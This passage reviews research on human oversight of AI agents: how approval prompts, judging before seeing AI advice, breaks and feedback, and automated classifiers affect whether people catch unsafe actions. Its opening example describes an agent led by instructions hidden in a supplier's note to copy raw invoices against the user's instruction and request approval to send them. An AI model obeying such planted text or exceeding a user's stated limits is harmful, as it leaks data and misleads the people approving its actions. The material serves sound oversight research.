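A well-timed prompt is little use if it leaves out what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains raw invoices.

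The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each kind. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
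| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People became more cautious, but they also got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Their sensitivity (d′), with refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the statement of the consequence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information around the consequence helped further, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero.

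Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence statement, so a company could probably use consequence statements only for a few important actions. Because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, participants also had far more reason to stay alert than most programmers do.

### Judging before seeing the advice

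People may follow wrong advice partly because they see it before forming a view. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. About half the participants recorded their own judgement before seeing its assessment.

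| | Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement correct in both cases when the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Judging first protected people from the AI's mistake but also deprived them of its help. Most of that protection disappeared when they saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. At that point, 43.2% of them gave the correct answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

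Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's mistake outright, while 58 gave the correct answer. The other 67 chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. In an override rate, those 67 would count as resisting the AI, although the AI had led many of them away from the correct answer.

Agudo and colleagues also describe two experiments with better results. In one, by Green and Chen, people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, people who judged the ingredients of a meal before seeing the AI's advice did better when the AI was wrong, though they still showed some automation bias.

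Recording a first judgement also provides the starting estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice. But it does not make anyone read the advice, and a busy doctor who has already committed to an answer may see even less reason to read it.

### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shared shifts, and rotating reviewers between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They did not test these measures on people who oversee AI agents. The classic evidence comes from Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people watched a clock hand for rare double jumps. Participants missed more jumps after the first half hour, but alternating half-hour periods of watching and rest largely prevented this decline.

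Rotation may be less effective for people who approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much chance to tire.

Feedback after a test has slightly more direct support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, although practice may explain some of the gain. The other evidence comes from visual search, where feedback on planted targets helped students mainly with similar-looking targets.

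Training has limits when working conditions are the problem. Xie and colleagues conclude from their review of hospital nursing that a nurse's digital skills cannot make up for unusable software, too few staff or unclear accountability.

### Automated checks or human approval

If people miss most dangerous commands even when rested, an organisation could stop asking them about routine actions. The best evidence for doing so is Anthropic's trial, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Hossain and colleagues provide separate evidence from simulated office work, where their software blocked any action that it judged to break the user's instructions or that it could not assess. For one agent, this cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% and slightly reduced the amount of legitimate work completed. Neither system catches everything, and Hossain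 and colleagues' software missed about 11% of 120 violations.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who hand over routine work lose the skills they need when automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, since operators have the least practice when they have to step in. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that search engine users evaluate a result, while agent users are expected to authorise actions in a long plan already under way.

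Their evidence that AI agents weaken these skills is still thin. It includes programmers' accounts of their own work and early research on brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether an overseer catches fewer errors.

Experienced staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline compensated for many of the wrong risk scores, which is stronger evidence that human skill is worth keeping. An automated check using the same faulty data would probably have repeated the errors.

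Some people also want a human in charge for reasons other than accuracy. Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, even though human adjustments had made the predictions in their experiment slightly worse. The participants may not have known this, or they may have thought human authority was worth the loss of accuracy.

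The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, so that people can concentrate on consequential actions. The harder problem is keeping those people competent once software handles the routine cases.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers regularly do the work without AI. This could add few errors. If an AI is right 90% of the time and staff are right 80% of the time, having staff decide one case in 20 without it would add about one error per 200 decisions. Practising on old cases would add no errors, but staff would know that nothing depended on their answers.
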